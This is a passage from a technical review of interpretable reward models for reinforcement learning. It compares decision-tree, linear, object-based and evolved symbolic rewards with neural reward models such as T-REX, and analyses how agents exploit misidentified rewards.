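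Preference accuracy and return did not always fall by the same amount. Hard output lowered the ten-digit tree's accuracy by nine points but its return by only half as much. It lowered the class leaves' accuracy by four points without changing their return. The agent probably needs only a rough idea of where the high digits are, whereas mistaking a 2 for a 3 can reverse a close preference comparison.

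To show what a branch had learned, Kalra and Brown started with a blank image, switched on one pixel at a time and recorded how the routing probability changed. The resulting picture fully describes these branches because each pixel has the same weight whatever the rest of the image contains. In the four-digit tree, the root separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s. One lower branch then separated 1s from 2s using the vertical stroke of a 1 and the curves of a 2, and the other separated 3s from 0s using the point in the middle of a 3 and the left-hand curve of a 0. Although the tree was never given the digits' values, its four leaves came close to the true rewards.

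The ten-digit tree has 15 such branches, with almost 12,000 weights in total. Its root mostly separates upright strokes from curves, but 2s, 3s, 5s and 8s can go to either side depending on the handwriting. The pattern is hard to follow further down. This is the most demanding test of the readable versions. With hard output, the tree reached 92.9% of the best return, but its designers found it difficult to interpret.

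Frosst and Hinton improved such trees without making them larger. A tree of depth eight trained to classify digits from the correct labels reached at most 94.45% accuracy, compared with 99.21% for a neural network. When they trained the same kind of tree on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions, accuracy rose to 96.76%, so nearly half of the original gap came from how the tree learned. Kalra and Brown suggest distilling existing neural reward models into trees in the same way to inspect them. If the agent then trained on the tree instead of the network, people inspecting the tree would be reading the reward that the agent optimises.

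### T-REX and the Atari games

For the hardest test, Kalra and Brown compared their trees with T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation). *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method to train agents that outperform the examples they learn from. T-REX starts with mediocre attempts ranked from worst to best and trains a neural reward model to give higher total reward to clips from better attempts. The agent then trains on that reward without further feedback.

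For most games, Brown and colleagues cut about 6,000 pairs of clips from 12 recorded attempts. They hid the score and the number of lives so that the network could not read them off the screen. T-REX beat the best recorded attempt on seven of eight games. It scored 221.3 against 32 in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and 3,335.7 against 1,332 in Beam Rider, where the player shoots at enemy ships. When online workers ranked the recorded attempts, T-REX also beat those attempts on five of the eight games, even though the workers' choices agreed with the true scores only 63% to 88% of the time.

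Kalra and Brown trained small trees on the same collections of recorded games, with three convolutional branches and four interpolation leaves worth between 0 and 1. They soon found that some leaves were useless because no state ever reached them. They therefore trained a second version with a penalty from Frosst and Hinton that encourages each branch to use both sides equally:

penalty = −λ Σ (0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i))

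Here α_i is the average share of inputs that branch i sends left, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before multiplying by λ, a branch adds 0.69 to the penalty if it splits its inputs evenly and 2.31 if it sends 99% of them the same way.

The table gives the true game scores over ten training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets after each mean.

| Reward model | Breakout, mean | Breakout, IQM | Beam Rider, mean | Beam Rider, IQM |
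| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T-REX | 58.3 (42.4) | 48.9 | 323.1 (335.9) | 254.9 |
| Tree, soft | 20.2 (34.4) | 12.8 | 237.2 (322.2) | 94.9 |
| Tree, hard | 50.0 (105.3) | 16.6 | 189.4 (284.6) | 64.1 |
| Tree with penalty, soft | 83.5 (130.9) | 29.3 | 39.9 (40.7) | 30.2 |
| Tree with penalty, hard | 51.5 (100.6) | 15.0 | 107.6 (288.2) | 7.6 |

The best soft trees' interquartile mean scores were 60% of T-REX's on Breakout and 37% on Beam Rider, and the best hard trees' were 34% and 25%. These figures slightly overstate the trees' performance because they use whichever version did better on each game.

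One soft tree had a higher mean Breakout score than T-REX (83.5 against 58.3), but its low interquartile mean shows that a few very good runs produced most of that average. Scores varied so much across the ten runs of each method that the 25-point difference has a standard error of about 44, so the means don't clearly show which is better. T-REX would be safer for someone training only one agent, though someone who could train many and keep the best might prefer the tree.

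In Kalra and Brown's experiment, the T-REX baseline also scored only about a quarter of its 2019 result on Breakout and a tenth on Beam Rider, where it did worse than the average recorded attempt. They used a different training algorithm for 10 million steps, while Brown and colleagues trained for 50 million frames and reported the best of three runs. The comparison shows which rewards helped agents early in training or under a weaker algorithm, but not how the trees would do where T-REX works well.

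The penalty seemed to help the soft tree on Breakout but hurt it on Beam Rider. Frosst and Hinton warned that the penalty can reduce accuracy when the groups a branch needs to separate differ in size. Beam Rider may be such a case, because an enemy ship is hit in only a small share of frames, and an even split would mix those frames with ordinary ones.

### Sparse rewards or a late change

Kalra and Brown suggest that agents trained on hard outputs do worse on Atari because the rewards are too sparse. The Breakout tree without the penalty fits this idea. States reached only two of its four leaves, so its hard reward had two values, one for screens with many bricks missing and one for screens with few. An agent could remove many bricks with no change in reward before it received the higher value.

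But this is also the only tree whose hard output had a better interquartile mean than its soft output, 16.6 against 12.8. Soft output did better in the other three comparisons. By the ordinary mean, each did better in two. The Atari results vary too much between runs to establish that sparseness is the problem.

The late switch from soft to hard output is another possible explanation. On the ten-digit grid, the switch reduced preference accuracy from 90.83% to 81.78%. That test involves no agent, so sparse rewards cannot explain the drop.

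Marton and colleagues measured a similar effect in trees that choose actions. Their method, SYMPOL, uses hard yes-or-no questions from the start of training. It rounds each branch's decision to 0 or 1 when the tree chooses an action, but calculates weight adjustments as if it had not rounded. They compared it with soft trees and with soft trees made hard after training. Higher scores are better in all three tasks.

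| Policy | CartPole | Pendulum | LunarLander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft tree | 500 | −310 | −124 |
| Soft tree made hard after training | 128 | −1,343 | −221 |
| Tree trained hard from the start | 500 | −323 | −57 |
| Neural network | 500 | −191 | 241 |

On CartPole and Pendulum, almost all of the performance loss came from hardening the tree late. Hard trees could do as well as soft ones when trained as hard trees. On LunarLander, every tree did far worse than the network, so training a hard tree directly does not always match the network's performance. The comparison with reward trees is also imperfect, because hardening in this experiment replaced each branch's weighted sum with a test of a single feature. Kalra and Brown's hardening was a smaller change because it kept the weighted sums.

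Training a reward tree on its hard output from the beginning would help separate the two explanations. If the agents then did well, the late switch to hard output was the cause of their poor performance. If preference accuracy recovered but the agents still did badly, sparseness would be the more likely cause, and added shaping might help. The tension that Kalra and Brown report between readable rewards and good performance may therefore result partly from their training method.

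### Reading a convolutional branch

The Atari trees have only four leaves, but their branches are much harder to read than those for digits. Each input contains four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Even with a single filter, each branch would have about 1,700 weights. A picture of the weights no longer fully shows how a branch works, because the effect of one pixel depends on the pixels around it.

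Kalra and Brown therefore sorted recorded frames by their probability of going left at each branch, and looked at the frames at either end. In Breakout, the frames at one end had many bricks missing and those at the other had few missing. They found no sign that the tree recognised when the ball hits a brick, which is what earns points. This is another case of causal confusion, and it usually does no harm because an agent has to hit bricks to make them disappear. It could matter once a player clears the wall and a new one appears, since an agent trained on this reward might do better to leave a few bricks standing.

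The way clips were sampled may have encouraged this mistake. When Brown and colleagues paired two clips, the one from the better game never started earlier than the one from the worse game. They chose this rule partly to favour rewards that rise as a game progresses. A count of missing bricks rises in this way, so training on these pairs favours a tree that uses it.

In Beam Rider, one branch gave a reward of 1 to frames in which the player seemed about to hit an enemy ship, and 0 to frames in which a ship had just been hit, which the game marks with a yellow flash. Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, so the tree had apparently learned to treat every flash as bad. Agents trained on either the trees or T-REX often moved to one side of the screen and survived without ever firing. The researchers could see the problem in the trees before this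 behaviour appeared, but with T-REX they had to train agents to discover it.

This is useful evidence for trees, but sorting frames explains a model by examples, which also works on black boxes. Brown and colleagues had already printed the frames to which T-REX gave its highest and lowest rewards, along with maps of the parts of the screen that affected those rewards. The examples at either end show what tends to go with a high or low score in the recordings, but not what the branch would do with a frame unlike any of them, and an agent is likely to reach such frames.

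A tree with convolutional branches is therefore only partly interpretable by design. People can see each of the reward's values, of which there are at most four in hard output, and can inspect three decisions separately instead of one large network. But they have to infer what each decision means after the fact, as they would with a small neural network. Kalra and Brown made these inferences themselves, knowing how both games award points.

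### Objects in place of pixels

Later work has mostly tried to turn images into named objects before calculating a reward. In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a short description of an Atari game and a list of object types with properties such as position and size. The language model wrote the reward function as ordinary code, while the agent still saw only pixels. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the code gives a reward of 1 for reaching the top, adds a small reward for progress and subtracts 1 for touching a car.

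Agents trained on this code came close to those trained on the true score in two of four games, averaging 16.4 against 17.5 in Pong and 32.35 against 33.8 in Freeway. In Seaquest, they scored 672 against 1,132. In Skiing, both kinds of agent did worse than random play. When the researchers had the language model write rewards without first defining relations between the objects, the Freeway code failed to identify the player's chicken, and the agent scored 0. A programmer could find that bug by reading the code, but finding such a bug in a convolutional branch is much harder.

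These rewards are more readable than the Atari trees because the objects in each game had already been identified. Kaufmann and colleagues took the objects from software with access to the game's internal data, so the reward always had their correct positions. If a learned detector had found the objects instead, some of its mistakes would have passed into the reward. The study also has no neural reward model for comparison and uses neither Breakout nor Beam Rider, so it can't show whether using objects would have closed the gap between trees and T-REX.

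A model given named objects may still use the wrong ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents with object-based inputs coped better than pixel-based agents when Atari games were modified to look different. They still relied on shortcuts that failed when the rules changed. A learned reward over objects could have the same weakness, although its shortcuts would be easier to spot.

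In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to write programs that find the objects themselves. In one grid task, the program identifies a key as a yellow shape with more than four corners and counts it as collected when it disappears from the image. A person reading this rule can see that the program would also count the key as collected if something covered it. The researchers tested each program on two expert recordings and 100 random ones, and asked the model for a new version if it failed. One program for finding an M-shaped block took 11 failed attempts.

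The resulting rewards helped agents learn tasks in which the original reward came only at the end, including one grid that agents could not solve without them. Venuto and colleagues compared them with that original reward, not with a learned neural one. Their method had trouble with shadows, overlapping objects and objects of similar colours. In one set of robot tasks, the robot's arm was almost the same colour as the objects it had to move.

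Some of what matters in an image has no convenient name, so a third approach combines readable code with a neural network. For robots that handle objects, *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) adds a reward coded over named quantities to one from a network that scores images. It generates several versions of the code and keeps the one that best predicts a vision-language model's preferences. Choosing by task success alone can favour a reward that, for example, puts too much weight on driving in a nail, and the robot may then hit the nail with the hammer's handle.

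CoRe learned better policies than earlier methods on ten simulated tasks, but its code determines only part of the reward, and a network supplies the rest. Ni and colleagues limit each part to between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network has as much influence as the code. If the code scores one state 0.3 higher than another, the network can still reverse the order. Unlike shaping, the network can therefore change what the robot ultimately tries to do, and reading the code would not reveal the change.

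## Linear rewards over named features in robot control

In many robot tasks, the software already tracks the robot's joints and the objects around it, so engineers can name features without extracting them from images. Experiments comparing linear rewards over such features with more flexible models have had mixed results, which depend mostly on which features the linear reward includes.

### What one comparison reveals about the weights

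Under a linear reward, the return of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its feature totals Φ:

return = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₙΦₙ

Suppose a robot arm's movement has two features, its closeness to a laptop and its height above the table, with reward weights w₁ and w₂. The features total 3 and 10 for movement A, and 8 and 4 for movement B. If a person prefers A, then −5w₁ + 6w₂ must be above zero. If each unit of height lowers the reward by 1, each unit of closeness must lower it by more than 1.2.

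Each answer to a preference question divides the space of possible weights in two. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that keeps a probability distribution over the weights and chooses the question expected to remove the most of the remaining space. In a driving simulation, the method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions this way. However, the method needs someone to supply the right features first.

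### A golf shot in the middle of the range

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, considered linear rewards too limiting and used a Gaussian process instead. They compared the two in simulations of a car, with four features, and a robot that tosses an object, with two. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. When the true reward was quadratic, the linear model's accuracy varied widely from run to run, depending on how well a linear function happened to fit that reward.

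Ten people then taught a real robot a form of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the targets' locations, and its only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Each model learned from 15 comparisons, and the person then rated its best shot from 1 to 9.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Rating of best shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
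| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

A linear reward is always highest at the limits of speed and angle, so optimizing it could never produce a shot at a target in the middle. Each person answered only five questions in the accuracy test, so the 12-point gap is six answers out of 50. The ratings differ more clearly. People rated the linear model's shots lower than those of the Gaussian process with random questions, even though the two models were equally accurate. A linear model can order many pairs of shots correctly and still give the wrong shot the highest reward.

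Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend linear rewards with an argument from Ng and Russell's work in 2000, which is that designers can put any non-linearity into the features. For example, a reward for staying 20 units from another aircraft can be written as

−(distance − 20)² = −distance² + 40 × distance − 400

The reward −(distance − 20)² is a weighted sum plus a constant if distance and squared distance are separate features. Bıyık and colleagues' quadratic rewards would also become linear if the feature list included squares and products, but the car would then have 14 features instead of four. The longer list is harder to read. Someone who sees a weight of −1 on squared distance and 40 on distance has to do some algebra to find that the ideal distance is 20.

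Squared features would not be enough for mini-golf, because people could score the targets in any pattern and a quadratic has at most one peak away from the edges. Eight features, one for hitting each target, would work perfectly, with the person's scores as the weights. But an engineer would have to know where the targets are to write those features.

### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

When nobody has written the right feature, a person may be able to demonstrate it. In Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a person teaches a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop by placing the arm above the laptop and moving it outwards. The feature's value should fall steadily along this path, so a typical path of 31 positions gives 465 pairs of positions whose order is known. A small neural network learns the feature from these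 pairs, and the robot then learns how much weight to give it.

The researchers compared this method with a neural reward model that learned from full demonstrations of the task. In the first experiment, both methods started with one of the two features that mattered. The linear reward was closer to the true reward at every amount of data, and on average it also led to better movements. It was still more accurate when 12 novices taught the missing feature in a simulator, even though the neural model learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real robot.

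In the second experiment, the robot started with no features. When the true reward depended only on height above the table, the neural model eventually learned it well. When the true reward depended on two or three features, the linear reward was more accurate if an expert had taught the features. With the novices' features, the linear reward had no reliable advantage.

These tests favoured the linear reward because the true reward was an exact weighted sum of the features being taught. But a linear form was not enough by itself. When Bobu and colleagues tried a linear reward over features from random neural networks, it was consistently worse than the neural reward model.

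The result is also only partly readable. A person can read the weights, but each feature is a small neural network named for what the teacher intended it to measure. The networks for height and for distance from the laptop closely matched the intended features. Another, meant to discourage the arm from passing between two objects, captured only the general shape of the intended feature. A reader who saw a large weight on that feature would need to plot its values to find out what the robot was avoiding.

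### A spoon behind the head

A reward model that has the right features can still fail if it can also use the wrong ones. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-joint arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

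The researchers recorded expert agents with different amounts of random action mixed in, and an oracle labelled 52,326 pairs of recordings. A neural reward model with two hidden layers learned from these labels. Its inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward.

| Task | Preference accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
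| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the successful agent trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation did not cause the failures. In Reacher, the learned-reward totals were 45.0 and 3.4, respectively.

In Feeding, most of the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. In these, a spoon further back was nearly always closer to the mouth, so the model learned to reward moving it back. The agent then carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, joint speed was slightly higher in good states than in bad ones, so the model slightly rewarded speed. The agent folded its arm and spun far faster than in any recording.

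More comparisons did not reliably solve the problem. In Feeding, success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with 52,326. But in Reacher, the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 over the same range, even though preference accuracy improved. Accuracy was also a poor guide to behaviour when the oracle's answers were noisy. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

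### Are simpler rewards safer?

If a large network can learn such accidental patterns, a smaller model might seem safer. Tien and colleagues found some support for this. They compared a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units with one that had three layers of 256, and measured each model's EPIC distance from the true reward. Converted back to correlations, the distances are:

| Reward model | On the training recordings | On the trained agent's behaviour |
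| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller network | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Larger network | 0.91 | 0.00 |

The larger network matched the true reward slightly better on the recordings but not at all on the behaviour that followed. Extra capacity helped steadily only in Feeding with the largest data set. In Reacher with that much data, performance first rose with model size and then fell below that of the smallest model. With little data, larger models generally did worse.

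But even the smaller network was badly wrong about the agent's behaviour, and because every model in the study was a neural network, the results don't show how a linear reward would perform. The Feeding task suggests that it could do worse. The inputs give the spoon's position relative to the mouth as signed offsets, which are negative on one side and positive on the other. The network failed to learn that the reward should peak at zero, although a neural network can learn this. A linear reward over the same offsets can't peak at zero, so it would make the same mistake however it was trained.

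In Reacher, too, a linear reward with a positive weight on joint speed would grow without limit as the agent spins faster. The true reward penalizes distance to the target and squared motor effort. A linear reward with those two quantities as features would need only two weights to match it exactly, and it would have no speed term for the agent to exploit.

A linear reward makes these mistakes easier to find. Tien and colleagues had to plot how the network's output changed with each input at each moment to discover that it rewarded speed. In a linear reward, a reader would see a positive weight on "joint speed" and could question it.

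### What a shorter list costs

A *sparse* linear reward has few non-zero weights, so it is easier to read. None of these studies measured how performance changes as weights are removed one by one from a linear reward. The closest evidence comes from Tien and colleagues, who removed inputs from their neural reward models.

Eight of the 13 inputs in Reacher had no effect on the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and the gain was almost proportional to the number removed. In Feeding, removing the irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the model was misusing the spoon's position, which does affect the true reward.

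Removing an important input from a reward model can make the agent trained on it fail at the task. In Feeding, the agent succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's inputs included observations of the food. Without them, success fell to 4.0% because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The agent itself didn't need to observe the food, since one trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without doing so.

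One well-chosen feature can also replace a complicated combination of measurements. A scratch succeeds only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and does not press too hard. The network had all the measurements it needed to learn this rule, but it did not learn it with more data, larger networks or perfect labels. Adding a single feature that indicated whether the robot had just scratched greatly improved performance.

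Two methods try to choose a short list of features systematically. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with polynomial terms, such as squares and products of the measurements, and selects among them using an expert's demonstrations. The selected features were enough to recover rewards that captured the expert's behaviour in several non-linear control tasks.

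Shi and Knox instead start with a diagram of which quantities cause which others. Their algorithm finds a minimal set in which every important quantity is either included or accounted for by its causes. This shortens the list, but it can bring back the limits of a weighted sum. For example, a car's braking distance depends on the square of its speed, so a linear reward that replaced braking distance with speed would penalise high speeds too little compared with low ones.

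Shi and Knox fit the weights by constructing questions that each cut through the middle of the set of weights still possible. The number of questions needed then grows only slightly faster than the number of features. No answer can contradict an earlier one, which they count as an advantage, but this also means that one careless answer could permanently rule out the true weights without any later conflict to reveal the mistake. They have not yet tested the method in experiments.

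### Sixty-four features without names

People can interpret a linear reward only if they can interpret its features. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian REX, which uses a linear reward to play Atari games from images. The method first trains a neural network on 12 ranked recordings to turn each game state into 64 numbers. The network learns by predicting the recordings' ranking, the player's actions, the next state and the time between two states, and by reconstructing the image. The method then freezes the network and learns only the 64 weights that combine its outputs into a reward.

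Bayesian REX draws 200,000 plausible sets of weights, and an agent trains on either their average or the most probable set. The table compares the resulting game scores with those of T-REX, the neural reward model that Kalra and Brown later used as their baseline.

| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX, average weights | Bayesian REX, most probable weights | T-REX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
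| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 |

The linear reward with average weights did better than T-REX in three of the five games. Nobody knows what any of its 64 features means, so this result is not evidence that a readable reward can match a neural one. Neural reward models also commonly end with a weighted sum of learned features, so they are linear in the same sense. The gains may also come from how the network learned its features, since training it on both the ranking and the other prediction tasks worked better than training it on either alone.

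The linear form made the computation fast, because the researchers could total the 64 features for each recording once and then test any set of weights with a few multiplications. A laptop produced 100,000 sets of weights in about five minutes, so the researchers could calculate a range of plausible returns for any policy instead of a single prediction.

They used this range to look for policies that exploit the reward. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had a predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents, although its true score was 0. It survived for almost 100,000 steps, so even a tiny reward per step would have added up to a large total. Its low 5th-percentile return was a warning sign, at −1,557.1 compared with 31.5 for the trained agent.

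In Breakout, the warning was misleading. The policy that did nothing had a predicted 5th-percentile return of 1.0, while an excellent agent with a true score of 401 had one of −370.2. None of the recordings scored above 32, so they provided little evidence about play that good. After the researchers added one ranked recording of each policy, the predictions ranked the policies correctly.

Because the 64 features were unnamed, the researchers had to think of testing a policy that does nothing to discover that the model rewarded merely surviving. If the features had been named, an engineer might have noticed this by looking at the weights.

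### Features written by language models

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models to write features that people can read. One model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might care about, drop anything that cannot be measured, and write each remaining feature as a Python function.

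The method then generates hypothetical trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature. In a task about pandemic rules, it might pair a few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. The trajectories in each pair differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier. These choices determine the weights of a linear reward, and no agent has to act in the environment.

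The researchers tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. Most of these rewards were non-linear. One of the pandemic rewards, for example, includes a penalty for tightening the rules when less than 0.5% of the population has been affected. A Python function can compute this condition as a single feature.

Each learned reward received a score for how well it reproduced the true ranking of 500 trajectories, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order. With preferences based on the true reward, the linear reward over the designed features scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards, while a linear reward over the raw measurements scored 0.44 and 0.07. Both are weighted sums, so the difference comes from the features. Part of the difference arose because the many irrelevant measurements led the method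 to select unhelpful questions.

The scores probably overestimate how well the method would do on new trajectories. The researchers could not use the true reward to label invented trajectories directly, so they fitted a substitute to the true ranking of 500 trajectories. They used the same 500 trajectories for the test.

The linear reward also needed far fewer preferences than a neural reward model trained on real trajectories. But the neural model received the raw measurements from every step, more than half a million inputs per trajectory in the insulin task. A second network, which received only the totals of those measurements, did about as well as the linear reward or somewhat worse. Neither network used the designed features, so the experiment doesn't show whether a linear reward is as good as a network when both have the same inputs.

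In the most practical version, a language model reads a description of the goals and answers the comparisons. With descriptions like those a careful person might write, the linear rewards scored 0.85 and 0.89 on the insulin tasks, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 when a language model wrote the entire reward from the same descriptions. The linear method scored only 0.20 on one of the traffic rewards, even with a description based on the true formula.

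Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train agents on any of these rewards. They argue that agreement over a varied set of trajectories is a better test than one policy's performance, and that training would be expensive. But a score of 0.85 means that, ignoring ties, the reward orders about 92.5% of pairs correctly. Tien and colleagues' reward for Itch Scratching ordered 92.8% of held-out pairs correctly, yet the robot trained on it almost never scratched the itch.

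## Reward formulas found by evolutionary search

A search over formulas can construct the squares, products and thresholds that a person has to supply for a linear reward. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates, then alters and combines them. Niekum and colleagues had already evolved reward programs in 2010 and 2011, according to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021), but Sheikh and colleagues used the idea to train neural network agents.

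Researchers used evolutionary search to find a formula that gives a reward at every step, for agents that otherwise receive only one score at the end of each attempt. The search used the true score of each attempt, not human feedback, so the experiments test whether agents can learn well from a formula but not whether a formula can capture what people want.

### Breeding formulas

The search stores each formula as an *expression tree*, a diagram in which operations branch into the numbers they act on. (It is not a decision tree.) The operations include arithmetic, sines and cosines, maximum and minimum, and a gate that chooses between two values depending on a third. The search then repeats three steps:

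1. Each formula has its own agent, a neural network policy that learns by gradient descent from that formula's rewards.
2. Each agent plays whole episodes, and its score is the total true reward.
3. The formulas of the best agents survive. New ones replace the rest through *mutation*, which swaps part of a formula for a random part, and *crossover*, which combines parts of two formulas.

Crossover could, for example, combine −|distance − 20| with min(altitude, 50) to give −|distance − min(altitude, 50)|. The search keeps the new formula if the agent trained with it scores well, without checking whether the formula makes sense.

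A second population contains policies without reward formulas. The search mutates and recombines their network weights, using the same episode scores. Both populations save their experience in a shared memory. The agents with formulas learn from all of it, so an agent that explores badly can still learn from an evolved policy's good attempt. In the main robot experiments, each population had 25 policies, and the system's result was the score of the best policy in either population.

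In newer systems such as *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) and *R^2E* (2026), a language model does the mutation and crossover.

### Robots, small games and football

Sheikh and colleagues first tested their system on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which robots called HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Swimmer must move forward. They compared the full system with evolved policies alone, with agents trained on formulas alone, and with *curiosity*, a neural method that gives an agent extra reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict. They ran each method five times per task, for 150 million frames.

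The full system did best on every robot except Swimmer, where evolution alone learned slightly faster. Agents trained on formulas alone did poorly on all four robots, though they did slightly better than curiosity on three.

The next four tasks had a fixed list of actions: LunarLander, the maze game Amidar, PixelCopter (steering a dot through a cavern) and Catcher (catching falling objects). The full system beat curiosity on the first three and did about as well on Catcher. Sheikh and colleagues write that agents trained on formulas alone reached the maximum score on PixelCopter and Catcher, but in their chart's caption they say these agents solved LunarLander and Amidar.

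The football tests compared the full system and evolution alone with IMPALA, an established method that received reward at every step. All three succeeded within 5 million steps when shooting at an empty goal. With three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, IMPALA did better, but the full system came fairly close using only total scores.

### Why curiosity is the wrong opponent

These results do not show that a formula makes a better reward than a neural network, because curiosity has a different purpose. Its networks reward surprise and were not selected for how well their agents played, while the formulas went through generations of selection on that measure. The curiosity agents had the advantage of receiving the true reward at every step, yet they failed on all four robots. The underlying training algorithm normally does well on such tasks, so the curiosity bonus or its settings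 may have interfered with learning.

The full system's lead over evolution alone is more informative. In the published algorithm, evolved policies never learn from the agents with formulas, so the lead must come from agents trained on formulas. On the robot tasks, those agents did poorly on their own but well with access to the evolved policies' experience. This suggests that some formulas were useful rewards and that poor exploration had held the agents back. However, the experiment doesn't show how much the formulas' content mattered, because no agents in the same system learned from random formulas.

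A fair test would change only the form of the reward. It would replace each formula with a small neural network that takes the same inputs, and search by mutating and recombining the network's weights. Both versions would get the same number of candidates, frames and episode scores. The researchers would then freeze each winning reward and train new agents on it from scratch, because an agent in the evolving system may have learned from several formulas in turn.

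The evolved formulas could also be compared with a neural reward that learns by gradient descent to improve the agent's true score. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) added such a reward to the true reward and improved performance on most of their Atari and MuJoCo tasks. Sheikh and colleagues cite this method but did not compare their own with it.

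Human feedback could not easily replace the scores in this search, because every attempt needs one. If an attempt lasts 1,000 frames, 150 million frames contain 150,000 attempts, whereas the aircraft experiments used 1,000 comparisons per run.

### Twenty-two operations that ignore the game

Sheikh and colleagues print one evolved formula for PixelCopter. They count 22 operations in it, compared with 5,634 parameters in the curiosity networks. They say it is easier to analyse than a network, but decline to call it interpretable.

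In PixelCopter, the only control is a push upwards. The PyGame Learning Environment's *Pixelcopter* page lists the true reward as +1 for each block passed and −1 for a crash. The formula's inputs are seven measurements of the game, plus the agent's action. Without a few parts that can never affect the result, it is

reward = min(action / 10, z)
z = 1 if A = B, otherwise 0
A = −|action − min(tan(cos(distance to next block)), cos(distance to ceiling))|
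B = action² if the copter's position is zero or above, otherwise M / 10
M = the largest of 1, distance to floor, action, position × block bottom, and block top × (block bottom − 1)

The researchers write that the formula appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of position. In fact, position has no effect on the reward. A is minus an absolute value, so it is never above zero. B is either a square or at least 0.1, so it is never below zero. They can be equal only if both are zero, which requires the action to be zero. In that case z is 1, but action / 10 is 0, so the reward is 0. In every other case z is 0. The whole formula therefore reduces to

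reward = min(action / 10, 0)

None of the seven measurements of the game remains in the formula. If the two choices are coded as 0 and 1, as is common, the reward is always zero. If they are coded as −1 and 1, the agent loses 0.1 for one choice and nothing for the other, wherever the copter is. An agent that fully optimised that reward would always make the same choice and crash.

The printed code may differ from the code that ran. The search could also have kept a useless formula, because it selects formulas only by their agents' scores. The published algorithm replaces formulas between generations but has no step that resets the agents' networks. An agent may therefore score well because of what it learned under an earlier formula, while the search attributes that score to the current one.

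This formula is short but not readable, since even the people who published it misdescribed what it depends on. Its shortness is still somewhat useful, because a few lines of algebra prove that, for every possible input, the reward does not depend on the game. Testing a network would show this only for the inputs tested.

### What makes a formula hard to read

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured the difference between short and readable. In an online survey, 334 people answered questions about random formulas, such as what a formula's output would be for given inputs, or whether its value could grow without limit. The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and fitted a linear model to the result:

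readability = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Here, a formula's symbols are all its variables, constants and operations. Sines, cosines, roots and powers count as non-arithmetic operations, and a nesting is one of these operations applied directly to the result of another.

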